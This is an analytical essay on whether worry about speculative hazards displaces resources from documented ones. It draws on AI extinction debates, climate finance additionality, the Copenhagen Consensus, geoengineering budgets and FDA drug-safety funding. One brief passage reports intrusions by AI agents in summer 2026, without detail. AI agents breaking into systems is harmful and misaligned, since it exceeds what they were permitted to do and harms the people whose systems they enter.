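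Google searches are a more direct measure of attention. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher after extinction entered the news in spring 2023 than they had been between ChatGPT's release and that point. But interest in AI as a whole was also rising, which a simple regression on search data from January 2022 onwards tries to account for. For 14 topics, people and organisations connected with present harms, it estimates how interest changes when interest in existential risk rises by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series normally varies). Most of the estimates are indistinguishable from zero. Interest in the linguist Emily Bender rises by 0.4 standard deviations and in the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, by 0.3. Interest in copyright falls by 0.3 and in "AI ethics" by 0.1.

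I would not put much weight on any of these numbers.

The regression assumes that nothing else affects both kinds of interest at once, but a product launch or a lawsuit easily could. Many copyright issues also have nothing to do with AI.

Critics such as Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker suddenly gained many Twitter followers around the time that extinction warnings spread, presumably because journalists wanted someone to answer the warnings. Foundations also kept funding organisations that work on present harms, but grant decisions can take months or longer, so awards made in 2023 would show only the quickest and worst effects on funding.

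Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that there may be little evidence of displacement because the warnings never held much public attention. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to AI. A present harm could therefore still draw public attention after more than two years of prominent extinction warnings. In a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme, and jobs and children were the most effective. The researchers work for advocacy and policy organisations and were looking for messages that mobilise people, so the test measured persuasion rather than displacement.

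### Whether other causes compete

If worrying about one problem generally reduced worry about others, we would expect campaigners for other causes to complain about it too. *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* tests this with close parallels to the AI dispute, each pairing a large speculative hazard with a smaller present one. Nobody says that people should worry about the civil war in Ethiopia instead of nuclear war, or stop preparing for pandemics because pneumonia is killing people now, and both arguments sound odd. Even the argument that people should worry about climate change instead of sports and fashion is rare, though sport gets far more attention than AI safety.

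This is decent evidence that people don't usually think of worries as competing, but weaker evidence that they don't compete, because campaigners may keep quiet for other reasons. The essay suggests one, a gentleman's agreement in which each cause promotes itself and leaves the funders to choose. Under such an agreement, pandemic preparedness could take a good deal of funding from pneumonia without anyone complaining in public.

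Environmental politics is a harder case for the essay. Air pollution contributes to about 10% of deaths worldwide, and cutting it brings quick local benefits, yet climate change dominates environmental debate. Some people complain about this. Others answer that rich countries took up climate change after they had brought air pollution under control, and that poor countries never forgot about air pollution. Falling death rates don't settle the matter, since they might have fallen faster with more attention. Also, many people who care about present harms from AI dismiss future ones, but few environmentalists take the equivalent view, so the lack of open conflict over the environment may reflect agreement about the risks.

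### The resignation and the intrusions

The press gave modest coverage to the intrusions by AI agents in the summer of 2026. Jacob Coxon's resignation that September, in which he warned of extinction, drew far more. Some accounts say the difference was orders of magnitude, but they are based on impressions, not a count of articles.

The gap has ordinary explanations. Hacks are in the news every day, and this one did no known harm to the general public. Extinction is frightening, and the resignation gave reporters a person to write about. People in AI safety were also eager to talk to the press because they were frustrated that the intrusions had attracted so little notice.

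For critics, this is the best recent evidence that the news media favour a speculative catastrophe over a recorded event. It doesn't show that one displaced the other, because a resignation in September can't have reduced coverage of the intrusions in July and August. The resignation may even have led reporters to return to the intrusions as an illustration of what Coxon feared.

Total attention to AI can also grow a great deal. In Gallup polls, only about half a percent of respondents name AI or advancing technology as the most important issue, though many say they are concerned when asked about it directly. Because that share is so small, a story about extinction is more likely to take space from wars, elections or sport than from stories about biased software. Counting articles on hiring bias, deepfakes and chatbot harms in the same newspapers for several weeks before and after 8 September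 would test this. A fall beyond the usual weekly variation would give the critics evidence that the survey experiments can't provide.

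## How climate policy measured displaced money

For twenty years, economists and aid charities have argued about whether money for limiting future warming comes at the expense of people who are poor or ill now. That claim is premise 2 of the opportunity-cost argument, applied to climate. Climate change has already caused documented harm, so it is no longer a speculative hazard, but most of the damage that emission cuts would prevent is decades away.

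### Ranking projects under a fixed budget

The Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg thought governments would do more good by spending what the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty limiting rich countries' emissions, would cost on needs such as clean water. In May 2004 he gathered eight economists, three of them Nobel laureates, in Copenhagen for his project, the Copenhagen Consensus. He asked them how governments could best use an extra $50 billion to improve global welfare, particularly in developing countries.

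Specialists had written a paper on each of ten problems, including civil war, malnutrition and climate change, and two critics responded to each paper. The panel questioned authors and critics, then met in private. Each economist ranked the proposals, mainly by comparing costs with benefits, and the final order was the median of the eight rankings. The panel left out proposals it knew too little about, so only 17 of the 32 received a rank. These are the top four and the three on climate, with the ratings from the Minneapolis Fed's *Copenhagen Consensus priority proposals*:

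| Rank | Proposal | Rating | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control of HIV/AIDS | Very good | $27 billion |
| 2 | Vitamins and minerals for the malnourished | Very good | $12 billion |
| 3 | Free trade | Very good | Modest, with little or no public spending |
| 4 | Control of malaria | Very good | $13 billion |
| 15 | "Optimal" carbon tax | Bad | $128 trillion |
| 16 | The Kyoto Protocol | Bad | $94 trillion |
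| 17 | "Value-at-risk" carbon tax, set to guard against very high warming | Bad | $458 trillion |

The climate costs come from the economist William Cline, who wrote the paper on warming. In *Bjorn Lomborg and climate change mitigation*, Lomborg and Cline give these costs as present values for the period to 2300.

The HIV, nutrition and malaria programmes together cost $52 billion, so the $50 billion budget would have run out at the fourth-ranked proposal. The cheapest of the three climate options cost nearly 1,900 times the whole budget. Governments also impose carbon taxes rather than buy them.

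"Bad" also meant that the panel expected costs to exceed benefits. Such a project isn't worth funding even if nothing else competes for the budget, so the panel's verdict on climate didn't depend on opportunity cost.

### The objections, and Lomborg's replies

In *Seeking a global solution*, the economist Jeffrey Sachs objected mainly to the size of the budget. He took the $50 billion to be spread over five years, or $10 billion a year, which was about 0.03% of rich countries' income. Those countries had already agreed to work towards giving 0.7% of national income in aid, which would have raised another $140 billion a year, 14 times the annual budget. Sachs thought that so small a budget favoured cheap, narrow projects over large ones, and that the promised money would have removed the need to choose between fighting disease and slowing climate change.

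Lomborg (2005), in *$50 billion*, agreed that the sum was too small but called it realistic, even slightly optimistic, because the share of income that rich countries gave in aid had halved since 1965. He added that a larger budget would fund more of the list without changing its order.

That second reply holds only if each project does about as much good per dollar at any size. Suppose a sea wall costs $80 billion and prevents $400 billion of flood damage, while every rival project returns $3 per dollar. A city with $50 billion could build only part of the wall, which would stop no floods, so the project would rank last. With $100 billion, the city could build the whole wall, which would return $5 per dollar and rank first.

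Cutting emissions may be a little like the sea wall. When Lomborg repeated the exercise in 2008 with $75 billion, emission cuts came last again. According to The New Republic's *Splitting The Baby In Copenhagen*, the panellist Thomas Schelling said this was partly because spending $75 billion on cutting greenhouse gases would achieve almost nothing, which supports Sachs. But the panel also had an estimate for a much larger programme, which would spend $800 billion by 2100 and produce only $685 billion of benefits, so a bigger budget would not have made that particular plan worthwhile.

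Gary Yohe, one of the four economists who had assessed the plan, quarrelled with Lomborg in public over the result and then wrote a joint statement with him. Lomborg and Yohe (2008) report in *It's not about us* that Yohe and his co-authors blamed the plan's failure on faulty design. They had assumed, for example, that only developed countries would limit their emissions before 2100. Bringing in China and India sooner, or leaving most of the cuts until after 2050, raised the estimated benefits well above the costs. A mix of emission cuts, energy research and health measures had estimated benefits of 2.7 times its cost. The panel still ranked that mix near the bottom, below a proposal for energy research alone, which had estimated benefits of up to 11 times its cost and came 14th.

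Any funder who compares present work with long-horizon work can make the same mistake. If the long-horizon candidate is a poor one, its defeat is weak evidence about the alternatives nobody proposed.

Sachs made a related complaint about the 2004 ranking. Cline had estimated that the central carbon tax would return about twice its cost, and both of his critics favoured early limits on emissions that would tighten later. The panel was interested in a tax that started low and rose, but nobody had presented one in detail, so the panel did not rank it. Schelling later said he would have ranked a more modest climate proposal higher.

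Sachs also thought the panel had ranked some projects as rivals even though they were complements that depended on each other. The panel rated HIV and malaria control "very good" and a broad expansion of basic health services only "fair". But Anne Mills, who had written the paper on disease, warned that neither HIV nor malaria control would succeed without stronger health services.

The discount rate mattered even more for climate. Economists use it to reduce the value of a benefit for each year that people must wait for it. At 1.5% a year, $100 of damage avoided a century from now counts as about $23 today. At 3% it counts as $5, and at 5% as 76 cents. Cline gave people's welfare the same weight whenever they lived, and discounted only because he expected future people to be richer, which gave a rate of about 1.5%. At that rate, his optimal tax had benefits of $271 trillion and costs of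 $128 trillion. The benefits no longer covered the costs once the rate reached about 2.5%, or about 3% for the value-at-risk tax.

Robert Mendelsohn, one of Cline's two critics, called it circular to choose a low discount rate because a higher one would make the effects of climate change look small. Cline saw no reason to adopt a high rate just because economists usually do. Their disagreement was partly about ethics, and more climate data would not have settled that part.

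Sachs also objected to the participants. The panel included no natural scientists or public-health specialists, and it had five days to review 32 proposals. Lomborg answered that a malaria expert would naturally choose malaria and a climate expert would choose climate, so economists had to make the comparison. This is a fair defence of having economists do the ranking, but it doesn't explain how they could have checked the medical and climate estimates in five days.

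The Australian economist John Quiggin made the objection that bears most directly on premise 2. The Copenhagen Consensus Center describes the project as covering money that rich countries spend to do good abroad. Quiggin (2005), in *Copenhagen review*, replied that the cost of cutting emissions is spread across drivers, factories, households and the rest of the economy, rather than held in a government fund that could go to an aid agency instead. If a government drops a carbon tax, motorists keep the money. Quiggin also pointed out that a global market in emission permits would have required rich countries to pay poor ones, so the climate policy could have paid for clean water.

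Evidence from Denmark about where the money goes is mixed. Lomborg reports that the Danish government spent more on HIV/AIDS because of the ranking, but Quiggin notes that the same government, which had put Lomborg in charge of its Environmental Assessment Institute, repeatedly cut the aid budget.

Because their budget was fixed, the eight economists had to assume that every dollar spent on one problem was taken from another. To find out whether climate spending really took money from the poor, researchers had to look at what governments did.

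### Additional to what?

Climate finance is a better test because much of it does come out of aid budgets. At the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer ones cut emissions and adapt to warming. They promised that the money would be "new and additional" but didn't say what it should be additional to. Additionality is the extent to which money is new and not moved from another purpose. Mitchell and Wickstead (2024), in *Baselines for the New Climate Goal*, call the missing baseline a major shortcoming of the promise. Some governments argued that "new and additional" covered only the first $30 billion, due by 2012.

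An analyst can measure new aid against three obvious baselines. The first is the level of aid in some past year, and everything above it counts as new. The second is a constant share of national income, so a growing country has to give more each year before anything counts. The third is the amount the country had already promised.

Mitchell, Ritchie and Tahmasebi, of the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, used the first approach in *Is Climate Finance Towards $100 Billion “New and Additional”?* (2021). They added up all of rich countries' development finance, including export credits and payments to bodies such as the World Bank, and asked whether the total had grown enough to cover the climate money that governments reported. They didn't try to decide which projects were really about the climate.

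The official figure for climate finance in 2018 was $78.9 billion, but at most $43.6 billion of that was new money. Public finance rose by $29 billion, from $178 billion in 2009 to $207 billion in 2018. Private investment that governments had helped to attract added $14.6 billion, on the generous assumption that there had been none in 2009. The remaining $35.3 billion of climate finance, or 45%, must have come from existing money.

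The 55% that might be additional is an upper limit, because the calculation counts all growth in development finance as climate finance. Over the same years, donors' spending on refugees at home rose by $7.5 billion, and their spending on scholarships and other student costs rose by $3.5 billion. If neither increase was for climate, the additional share falls to about 41%. Mitchell and colleagues also used current dollars, so part of the growth was inflation.

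The totals combine countries with very different records. Japan reported more than $9 billion of climate aid given directly to other countries in 2018, but its total direct aid had hardly grown since 2009. France reported $4 billion, while its total direct aid had grown by just under $1 billion. Germany raised both its climate finance and its total aid.

The aid charity CARE used the strictest baseline. *Seeing Double* (Hattle, 2023), a report for CARE Denmark, compared countries' aid spending with the old pledge of 0.7% of national income and counted only aid above that level as strongly additional. By this test, 7% of the climate finance reported between 2011 and 2020 was additional. Sixteen countries never exceeded 0.7% in those years, so none of their climate finance counted. CARE found that only Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded it consistently.

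Most of the gap between 55% and 7% comes from the baseline. When CARE applied two baselines to the same year, 2018, it got almost the same gap, as CARE's *How much climate finance is ‘new and additional’?* records:

| Baseline | Share of 2018 climate finance that is additional |
|---|---|
| Finance frozen at its 2009 level | At most 55% (Mitchell and colleagues), 46% (CARE, counting aid only) |
| Finance at its 2009 share of income | None for rich countries as a group |
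| Aid at the promised 0.7% of income | 6% (CARE) |

The middle row follows from Mitchell and colleagues' finding that total development finance fell slightly as a share of rich countries' income, to 0.45%.

CARE describes the other 93% as "taken directly from development aid", which is more than its test can establish. If a country raised its aid from 0.3% to 0.5% of its income and spent the whole increase on climate projects, none of that increase would be additional on CARE's baseline, even though no existing programme had lost money. CARE's measurements are strong evidence that governments counted the same money towards two promises. Poor countries have good reason to be angry about that broken promise, but breaking it isn't the same as displacing other aid.

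### One country's accounts

A hypothetical country gave $4 billion in aid in 2009, none of it for climate projects. By 2019 its economy had grown by a quarter, and it gave $5 billion in aid, including $1 billion for climate projects.

| | 2009 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| National income | $1,000 billion | $1,250 billion |
| Aid for health, schools and other purposes | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Climate aid | $0 | $1 billion |
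| Total aid | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| Total as a share of income | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The finance minister freezes the baseline at $4 billion. Total aid is $1 billion above that, so all the climate money is new, and she can point out that health and schools still receive as much as before.

A charity sets the baseline for aid at 0.4% of national income, which comes to $5 billion by 2019. Total aid has only kept pace with the economy, so by this measure none of the climate money is new. If aid had grown as usual without the climate programme, health and schools would have received $5 billion, which is $1 billion more than they got. A charity that used the 0.7% pledge as its baseline would expect $8.75 billion and would also count none of the climate money as additional.

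Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about what the country would have done if nobody had asked it for climate money, which the accounts can't show. If parliament would have frozen aid, the displacement rate d is 0. If it would have kept aid at 0.4% and given it all to health and schools, d is 1. If parliament had been about to cut aid to $3.5 billion and held back only because of enthusiasm for the climate programme, climate money protected the rest of the aid and d is −0.5.

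The same problem arises with AI auditing, because a critic who compares audit budgets with what governments ought to spend will find displacement almost everywhere, while a defender who compares them with last year's budgets will seldom find any.

### What the aid record supports

The frozen baseline, which assumes aid would otherwise have stayed flat, still allows a rough estimate of d. Devex's *Is climate finance diverting from development assistance* reports a Center for Global Development comparison in which climate finance had grown by $62 billion since 2009 and total development assistance by $41 billion. Even if all the new aid went to the climate, the other $21 billion came from elsewhere in the budget. On this baseline, d is therefore at least about 0.34, or 34 cents displaced for each added dollar of climate finance.

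The Center for Global Development's later analysis, *$100 Billion of Climate Finance Provided*, gives a similar figure. It estimates that rich countries passed the goal in 2022, two years late, with $106.8 billion, at least a third of which came from existing development budgets.

However, some of the apparent displacement may only be relabelling. Many donors report a project's whole cost as climate finance if the climate is its main purpose, and between 30% and 100% of the cost if it is a secondary one. Suppose an aid ministry has paid for the same irrigation scheme since 2008 and adds a climate label in 2015. Reported climate finance rises and other reported aid falls, but the farmers get the same water. Mitchell and colleagues say that much of Japan's climate aid was existing projects under a new label. In such a case, relabelling takes no money from the poor and adds none for the climate,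 so critics and defenders of climate spending would both be wrong about what happened.

Much of the money is also lent rather than given, as Oxfam's *Two Thirds Of Climate Funding For Global South Is Loans* (2025) reports. A loan repaid with interest costs the lender less than a grant of the same size, so it needn't displace as much, though the borrower also gains less.

I think the aid record is decent evidence for premise 2 in this field. Climate money and other aid pass through the same ministries, so I would be surprised if climate money could grow so quickly without any loss to other aid. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that nearly every climate dollar would otherwise have gone to the poor.

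The next target may increase competition for funds. Mitchell and Wickstead argued before the 2024 climate summit that a new goal of $200 billion a year would require no extra effort, while one above $400 billion would force major cuts to other development finance unless governments provided extra public money. Governments agreed on at least $300 billion a year by 2035.

### A small speculative budget beside a large one

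Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere or brightening clouds over the sea. Nobody has done this on a scale that changes the climate, and researchers infer most of its benefits and dangers from models and volcanic eruptions. Like long-horizon AI research, it is a small, speculative programme beside a much larger established one.

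Geoengineering research has sometimes done very well in formal rankings. When Lomborg's project ranked only climate policies in 2009, the Copenhagen Consensus table put research on whitening marine clouds first and a $20 carbon tax twelfth. Kemfert, who wrote *Lomborg's economists missed opportunity* with another invited expert, was surprised that geoengineering research had ranked above every proposal to put a price on carbon.

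One complaint critics make about geoengineering research is that it takes money from other climate work. Bickel and Lane, who wrote the geoengineering proposal for the 2009 exercise, asked for about 0.3% of a hypothetical climate budget of $250 billion a year, or $750 million, to be shared with research on removing carbon dioxide from the air. Even if all of it had come from other climate work, that work would have kept 99.7% of its money.

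The other complaint is that research weakens the will to cut emissions, because politicians and voters come to expect a cheap rescue. Economists call this moral hazard. If this expectation led governments to cut the other climate spending by just 1%, they would withdraw about $2.5 billion, more than three times the research budget. The displacement rate would then be above 3, which is impossible if the two programmes divide a fixed sum.

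Most experiments on the public haven't found that learning about solar geoengineering reduces people's mitigation efforts. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave more than 650 people in Germany the chance to pay for carbon offsets. People who had first learned about spraying particles into the stratosphere paid for more offsets than people who hadn't. They seem to have seen the technique as a threat and become keener to avoid needing it.

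Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022), in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, tested groups that had to prevent a simulated disaster. One player, the policymaker, decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others chose how much to contribute to ordinary prevention. The others kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to contribute less and often decided against geoengineering for that reason, though the group would have done better with both geoengineering and prevention.

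*The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies* (Campbell-Arvai et al., 2017) provides contrary evidence for a related technology. In its survey of 984 American adults, reading about some ways of removing carbon dioxide made climate change seem less threatening, which indirectly lowered support for cutting emissions. The results may differ because carbon removal sounds less frightening than altering sunlight. None of these experiments tested oil companies or finance ministries, which have stronger reasons than survey participants to welcome an excuse for delay.

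Actual budgets are far below what Bickel and Lane proposed. In 2021 the US National Academies recommended spending $100 million to $200 million over five years, as a minor part of American climate research. The largest recent public programme is run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science and announced projects worth £56.8 million in May 2025. The agency had started with £800 million for all its fields, so the projects competed for money with its other programmes, in subjects such as computing and robotics, and not directly with wind farms or flood defences. Stardust, an Israeli-American company that develops reflective particles, raised $60 million from private investors in autumn 2025.

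In the United States, the Trump administration's budget request for 2026 threatened both established and speculative climate research. It proposed closing the research office of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs much of the country's climate science and a small programme relevant to solar geoengineering. The request, which Congress doesn't have to follow, didn't present either kind of research as a reason to fund the other.

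### The Gates memo

Bill Gates revived the dispute on 28 October 2025, two weeks before the UN climate summit in Brazil. In his memo *Three tough truths about climate*, he accepted that warming is serious and will hurt poor people most, but denied that it will end civilisation. He wanted governments to judge their climate policies by human welfare more than by temperature, and he called health and prosperity the best defence against a warmer climate.

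Gates also wrote that a "doomsday outlook" had led much of the climate movement to focus too much on near-term emission goals, and that this was diverting resources from more effective ways to improve lives. He told reporters that he would accept another 0.1°C of warming in exchange for eradicating malaria.

Gates cited research suggesting that projected deaths from climate change fall by more than half when researchers account for the expected economic growth of poor countries. If so, development does much to protect people from climate change. This evidence concerns premise 4, the good that a dollar would do in its new use. Gates gave much less evidence for premise 2, that emission goals had taken the dollar from the poor.

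The climate scientist Michael Mann thought Gates had it backwards, because he saw no greater threat to developing countries than the climate crisis. Another climate scientist, Michael Oppenheimer, objected to presenting climate action and aid for the poor as a choice. Kristie Ebi, who studies how climate affects health, agreed that the UN negotiations should focus on health and well-being, but doubted that clean technology would spread as quickly as Gates assumed. Chris Field, a climate scientist at Stanford, thought there was room to discuss whether people talk about the crisis too pessimistically, and favoured investing in both the short and the long term.

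Sachs gave much the same answer 21 years after his attack on the Copenhagen Consensus. He saw no reason to choose between poverty reduction and the energy transition, since the world could afford both. He was probably right that it could, but an aid minister with a fixed budget still has to choose, and so does Gates, who pays for vaccines and clean-energy ventures from the same fortune.

The trade between limiting warming and preventing malaria is different because nobody is in a position to make it. Quiggin pointed out in 2005 that no single fund holds both the money to avoid a tenth of a degree of warming and the budget for bed nets.

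Events in 2025 also counted against premise 3, the assumption that money withdrawn from one cause will go to the other. In February the British government announced that it would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027, with the savings going to defence. The Trump administration cancelled $4 billion in pledges to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries. It didn't pass the money to global health, and by July it had closed USAID, the agency that ran much of America's work on malaria.

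## Drug safety, biodefence and money that cannot be moved

Premise 3 of the opportunity-cost argument is that someone could take a resource from a speculative hazard, and that it would then go to a documented one. This is often false of earmarked money, which a law or a donor restricts to one purpose. American drug regulators have worked with earmarked money since 1992, and American microbiologists argued over it in 2005. Budgets and grant counts from both cases make it possible to check where the money could have gone.

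An earmarked gift may not increase spending on its stated purpose. Suppose an agency spends $20 million of its general budget on inspecting new bridges and another $20 million on repairing old ones. A donor then gives it $5 million for inspections only. The agency can spend the gift on inspections and move $5 million of its own money from inspections to repairs. Inspections still get $20 million and repairs now get $25 million, so in effect the whole gift has gone to repairs.

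A careful donor will therefore require the agency to keep up its own spending on new bridges. This stops the agency from moving that money to other work, but it leaves less for repairs if the general budget falls to $36 million. An agency that shared the cut equally would spend $18 million on repairs, while one that had promised $20 million to new bridges would have only $16 million left for repairs. So an earmarked gift can shrink other work even if nobody could have spent the gift itself on that work.

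### The two halves of drug safety

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks the safety of medicines at two stages. Before a company may sell a drug, FDA staff review its animal studies and clinical trials and decide whether the known benefits outweigh the known risks. After approval, the agency collects reports of harm to patients, and in the mid-2000s it received more than 400,000 a year. Its epidemiologists sometimes then compare how often a problem occurs in people who take the drug and people who don't.

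Surveillance is necessary because trials are small. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people will probably miss it. If two million people then take the drug, about 200 will have the reaction.

Review therefore deals mostly with harm that hasn't happened yet, and surveillance with harm that has. This division doesn't exactly match the one between speculative and documented hazards, because trials can record real injuries. The National Academies cite muraglitazar, a diabetes drug. Patients who took it in premarket trials had significantly more deaths, heart attacks, strokes and heart failure. Reviewers also have to judge whether a drug works, which isn't a question about hazards.

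The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared the FDA's two main offices after several drug scandals. These are the figures for the 2005 fiscal year in GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006), with the last two rows worked out from the others:

| | Office of New Drugs | Office of Drug Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Review before approval | Surveillance after approval |
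| Staff | 715 | 106 |
| Spending | $110.6 million | $26.9 million |
| Paid for by company fees | $57.2 million | $7.6 million |
| Paid for by other money | $53.4 million | $19.3 million |
| Share from fees | 52% | 28% |

The gap between the two halves is smaller than it appears from staff numbers alone. The FDA estimated that the Office of New Drugs spent 51% of its working time on safety, before or after approval. If that share applies to all 715 of its staff, it equals the work of about 365 people, more than three times the staff of the Office of Drug Safety.

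The Office of New Drugs also had the power to decide what to do about a dangerous drug already on sale, while the Office of Drug Safety only advised it. The unit that did most of the surveillance had 47 staff and produced about 600 safety analyses in 2004. The Office of New Drugs had asked for 71% of them, and the unit had started only 7% on its own initiative. The safety office and its predecessors had gone through eight directors in ten years.

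### Fees for review only

Much of the imbalance in funding goes back to the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Under the act, drug companies pay fees to the FDA, which promised in return to meet deadlines. The agency used the fees to hire more reviewers and decide on applications faster. Congress restricted the fees to the review of new drugs, so the FDA couldn't spend them on monitoring drugs it had already approved.

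For the first ten years, premise 3 was false of this money. An FDA commissioner who thought surveillance more valuable than review could not legally transfer the fees to it, and if Congress had abolished the fees, the companies would have kept the money. The opportunity cost of hiring a reviewer with the fees was therefore only the chance to hire a different one.

The fees could still affect surveillance. The law let the FDA collect them only if it kept up its own spending on review, adjusted for inflation. When money was tight, the agency had to make cuts elsewhere, and surveillance was one of the things it could cut. Faster approvals also meant that new drugs reached patients sooner, which gave the surveillance staff more to monitor.

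Congress loosened the restriction when it renewed the act in 2002. The FDA agreed to spend almost $71 million over five years, or about $14 million a year, on drug safety after approval. At first it could spend the money only on drugs in their first two or three years on the market. GAO reports that the FDA used fees to improve its system for collecting reports of harm and to buy outside data.

By 2005 Congress could also have moved money without touching the fees, because the Office of New Drugs received $53.4 million from other sources. If Congress had relaxed its own condition and transferred $10 million of that to the safety office, the Office of New Drugs' budget would have fallen by 9% and the safety office's would have risen by 37%. A critic who wanted more surveillance therefore had a workable proposal, provided he asked Congress to move money from the general budget.

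### Vioxx

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, became the best-known example used to argue for more surveillance. Merck began selling it in the United States in May 1999 and withdrew it in September 2004, after a trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, estimated with colleagues that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They projected this range by applying the increases in risk from two clinical trials to the people who had taken the drug, rather than by counting patients.

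With harm on that scale, surveillance doesn't have to achieve much to justify its cost. Vioxx was on sale for about 64 months. If its use had been even over that time, each month would have brought at least 1,375 extra cases. The Office of Drug Safety cost $26.9 million in 2005. If a year's budget had brought the withdrawal forward by one month, each avoided case would have cost less than $20,000.

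It's less clear that a lack of money was the FDA's problem. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame a painkiller and report it. Better data on large groups of patients might have shown the pattern earlier, and such data are expensive. But at a congressional hearing in November 2004, the FDA's critics alleged that it had obtained evidence of the danger in 2001 and acted too slowly. If they were right, extra surveillance might only have added to the evidence the agency already had.

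GAO found problems of this second kind. Its case studies were of four other drugs, so its findings may not apply in full to Vioxx. The FDA had no criteria for deciding which safety measures to take or when. Managers in the safety office didn't systematically track its recommendations, and the office didn't always know how the review office had responded to them. The FDA had little power to make companies study drugs already on sale. It could withdraw approval but rarely did, and companies had voluntarily made all ten withdrawals for safety reasons since 2000.

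The Institute of Medicine, a body of experts that advises the government on health, reached similar conclusions in September 2006. Landers (2006) reported in *Institute of Medicine report urges major changes at Food and Drug Administration* that it wanted more money for the FDA and broader authority to require monitoring after approval. The trade magazine MM&M highlighted its complaint that deadlines tied to the fees had led to "subservience of the safety function". However, the committee states in the published edition, *The Future of Drug Safety* (Institute of Medicine, 2007), that it didn't try to establish whether there was a drug safety crisis, so the report is better evidence about how the agency worked than about how many patients the imbalance had harmed.

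The FDA blamed a shortage of money for its delay in giving the safety office more responsibility. GAO rejected this explanation and said the agency needed a deadline, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Safety Reforms Not Enough To Fix Problems, IoM Committee Says*.

Moving $10 million from review to surveillance in 2003 might therefore have achieved less than hoped. The money would have paid for more analyses, but the safety office would have sent them to the same review office, and there would still have been no rule about what to do next.

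### The 2007 reform

In September 2007, Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which gave the FDA new authority over drug safety and more money for it from both general taxation and fees, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) later reported. The FDA could now order companies to study drugs already on sale and to change their labels. The act set aside an extra $225 million in fees for drug safety over five years and removed the rule that fees could pay only for monitoring recently approved drugs.

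Two years after the reform, GAO's *Drug Safety* (2009) found that the FDA had begun to improve surveillance but still called for further action.

Money that Congress had earmarked for review took 15 years to become available for surveillance on a large scale. The restriction changed when the law came up for renewal, which happens every five years. At each renewal, the FDA and the companies negotiate what the fees will pay for, and then Congress votes. Between renewals, officials have to treat the fees as fixed. The current programme expires at the end of September 2027, so anyone who wants a larger share for surveillance has to win it in the present round.

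Companies also have some influence over how large the earmark can be. They agreed to pay the fees because they wanted quick decisions on their products. If Congress gave most of the fees to surveillance, the industry might well oppose the next renewal, and then there would be less money to divide.

### The thorough QT study

Drug review also includes a well-documented case of a costly search for a rare harm. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, the time on an electrocardiogram (ECG) from the start of the heart muscle's contraction to the end of its recharging for the next beat. In rare cases this leads to torsades de pointes, a heart rhythm disturbance that can be fatal. Propulsid, a heartburn drug, left the American market in 2000 because of this danger.

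There were thus recorded cases for some drugs, but for each new drug the danger is only a possibility. Since 2005 the FDA has followed an international guideline, known as E14, that made the "thorough QT study" the standard test for most new drugs that reach the bloodstream. Ji, Johannesen and Garnett (2025), in *FDA's insights*, explain how it works:

1. Healthy volunteers take the new drug, in doses high enough to cover the largest exposure that doctors expect in practice.
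2. For comparison, volunteers also take a placebo and moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that lengthens the QT interval slightly. If the study can't detect the effect of moxifloxacin, it might miss the effect of the new drug too.
3. Researchers measure how far the interval has changed from its starting value, after correcting for heart rate, and subtract the change on placebo.
4. The drug passes if the upper 95% confidence limit for the average increase is below 10 milliseconds.

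A drug with an average increase of 4 milliseconds and an upper limit of 7 would pass, but one with an average of 6 and an upper limit of 12 would fail because the true effect could be above 10. An increase of 10 milliseconds isn't dangerous for a healthy volunteer, but it could be for a patient with a weak heart who takes a higher dose. If a drug fails, the FDA usually asks for more ECGs in later trials and doesn't automatically reject it.

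Each study costs between $2 million and $4 million, according to Applied Clinical Trials. Bouvy, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2012), in *The cost-effectiveness of drug regulation*, asked whether the guideline was worth the expense. They modelled a typical antipsychotic drug that lengthens the QT interval and enters the American and European markets, and compared the costs and health effects with and without the guideline.

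The guideline cost about €2.4 million for each sudden cardiac death it prevented, or €187,000 for each quality-adjusted life year (QALY), equivalent to one year of life in full health. European health services usually refuse to pay that much per QALY for a treatment. Bouvy and colleagues varied several of their assumptions, but the guideline was never good value.

Most of the cost in the model comes from ECGs to monitor patients who take the drug, not from the study itself. The model also covers a drug that lengthens the interval, whereas most drugs that go through the study do not. Because it covers a single marketed drug, it can't include the effects on drugs that never reach the market. Companies have become better at avoiding molecules that are likely to cause the problem, but some scientists worry that they have also abandoned promising drugs, and nobody knows whether the benefit is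 larger than the loss.

The cost-effectiveness of ECG screening depends heavily on who is screened. *Electrocardiographic Screening for Prolonged QT Interval to Reduce Sudden Cardiac Death*, a 2015 analysis, put the cost of screening all psychiatric inpatients at only $8,644 per QALY. Hospitals would have to screen 2,817 patients to prevent one death. Prolonged QT intervals are common in these patients, so each ECG is more likely to find a treatable problem. The low figure is uncertain, though, because it relies on experts' guesses about how often a long interval leads to torsades.

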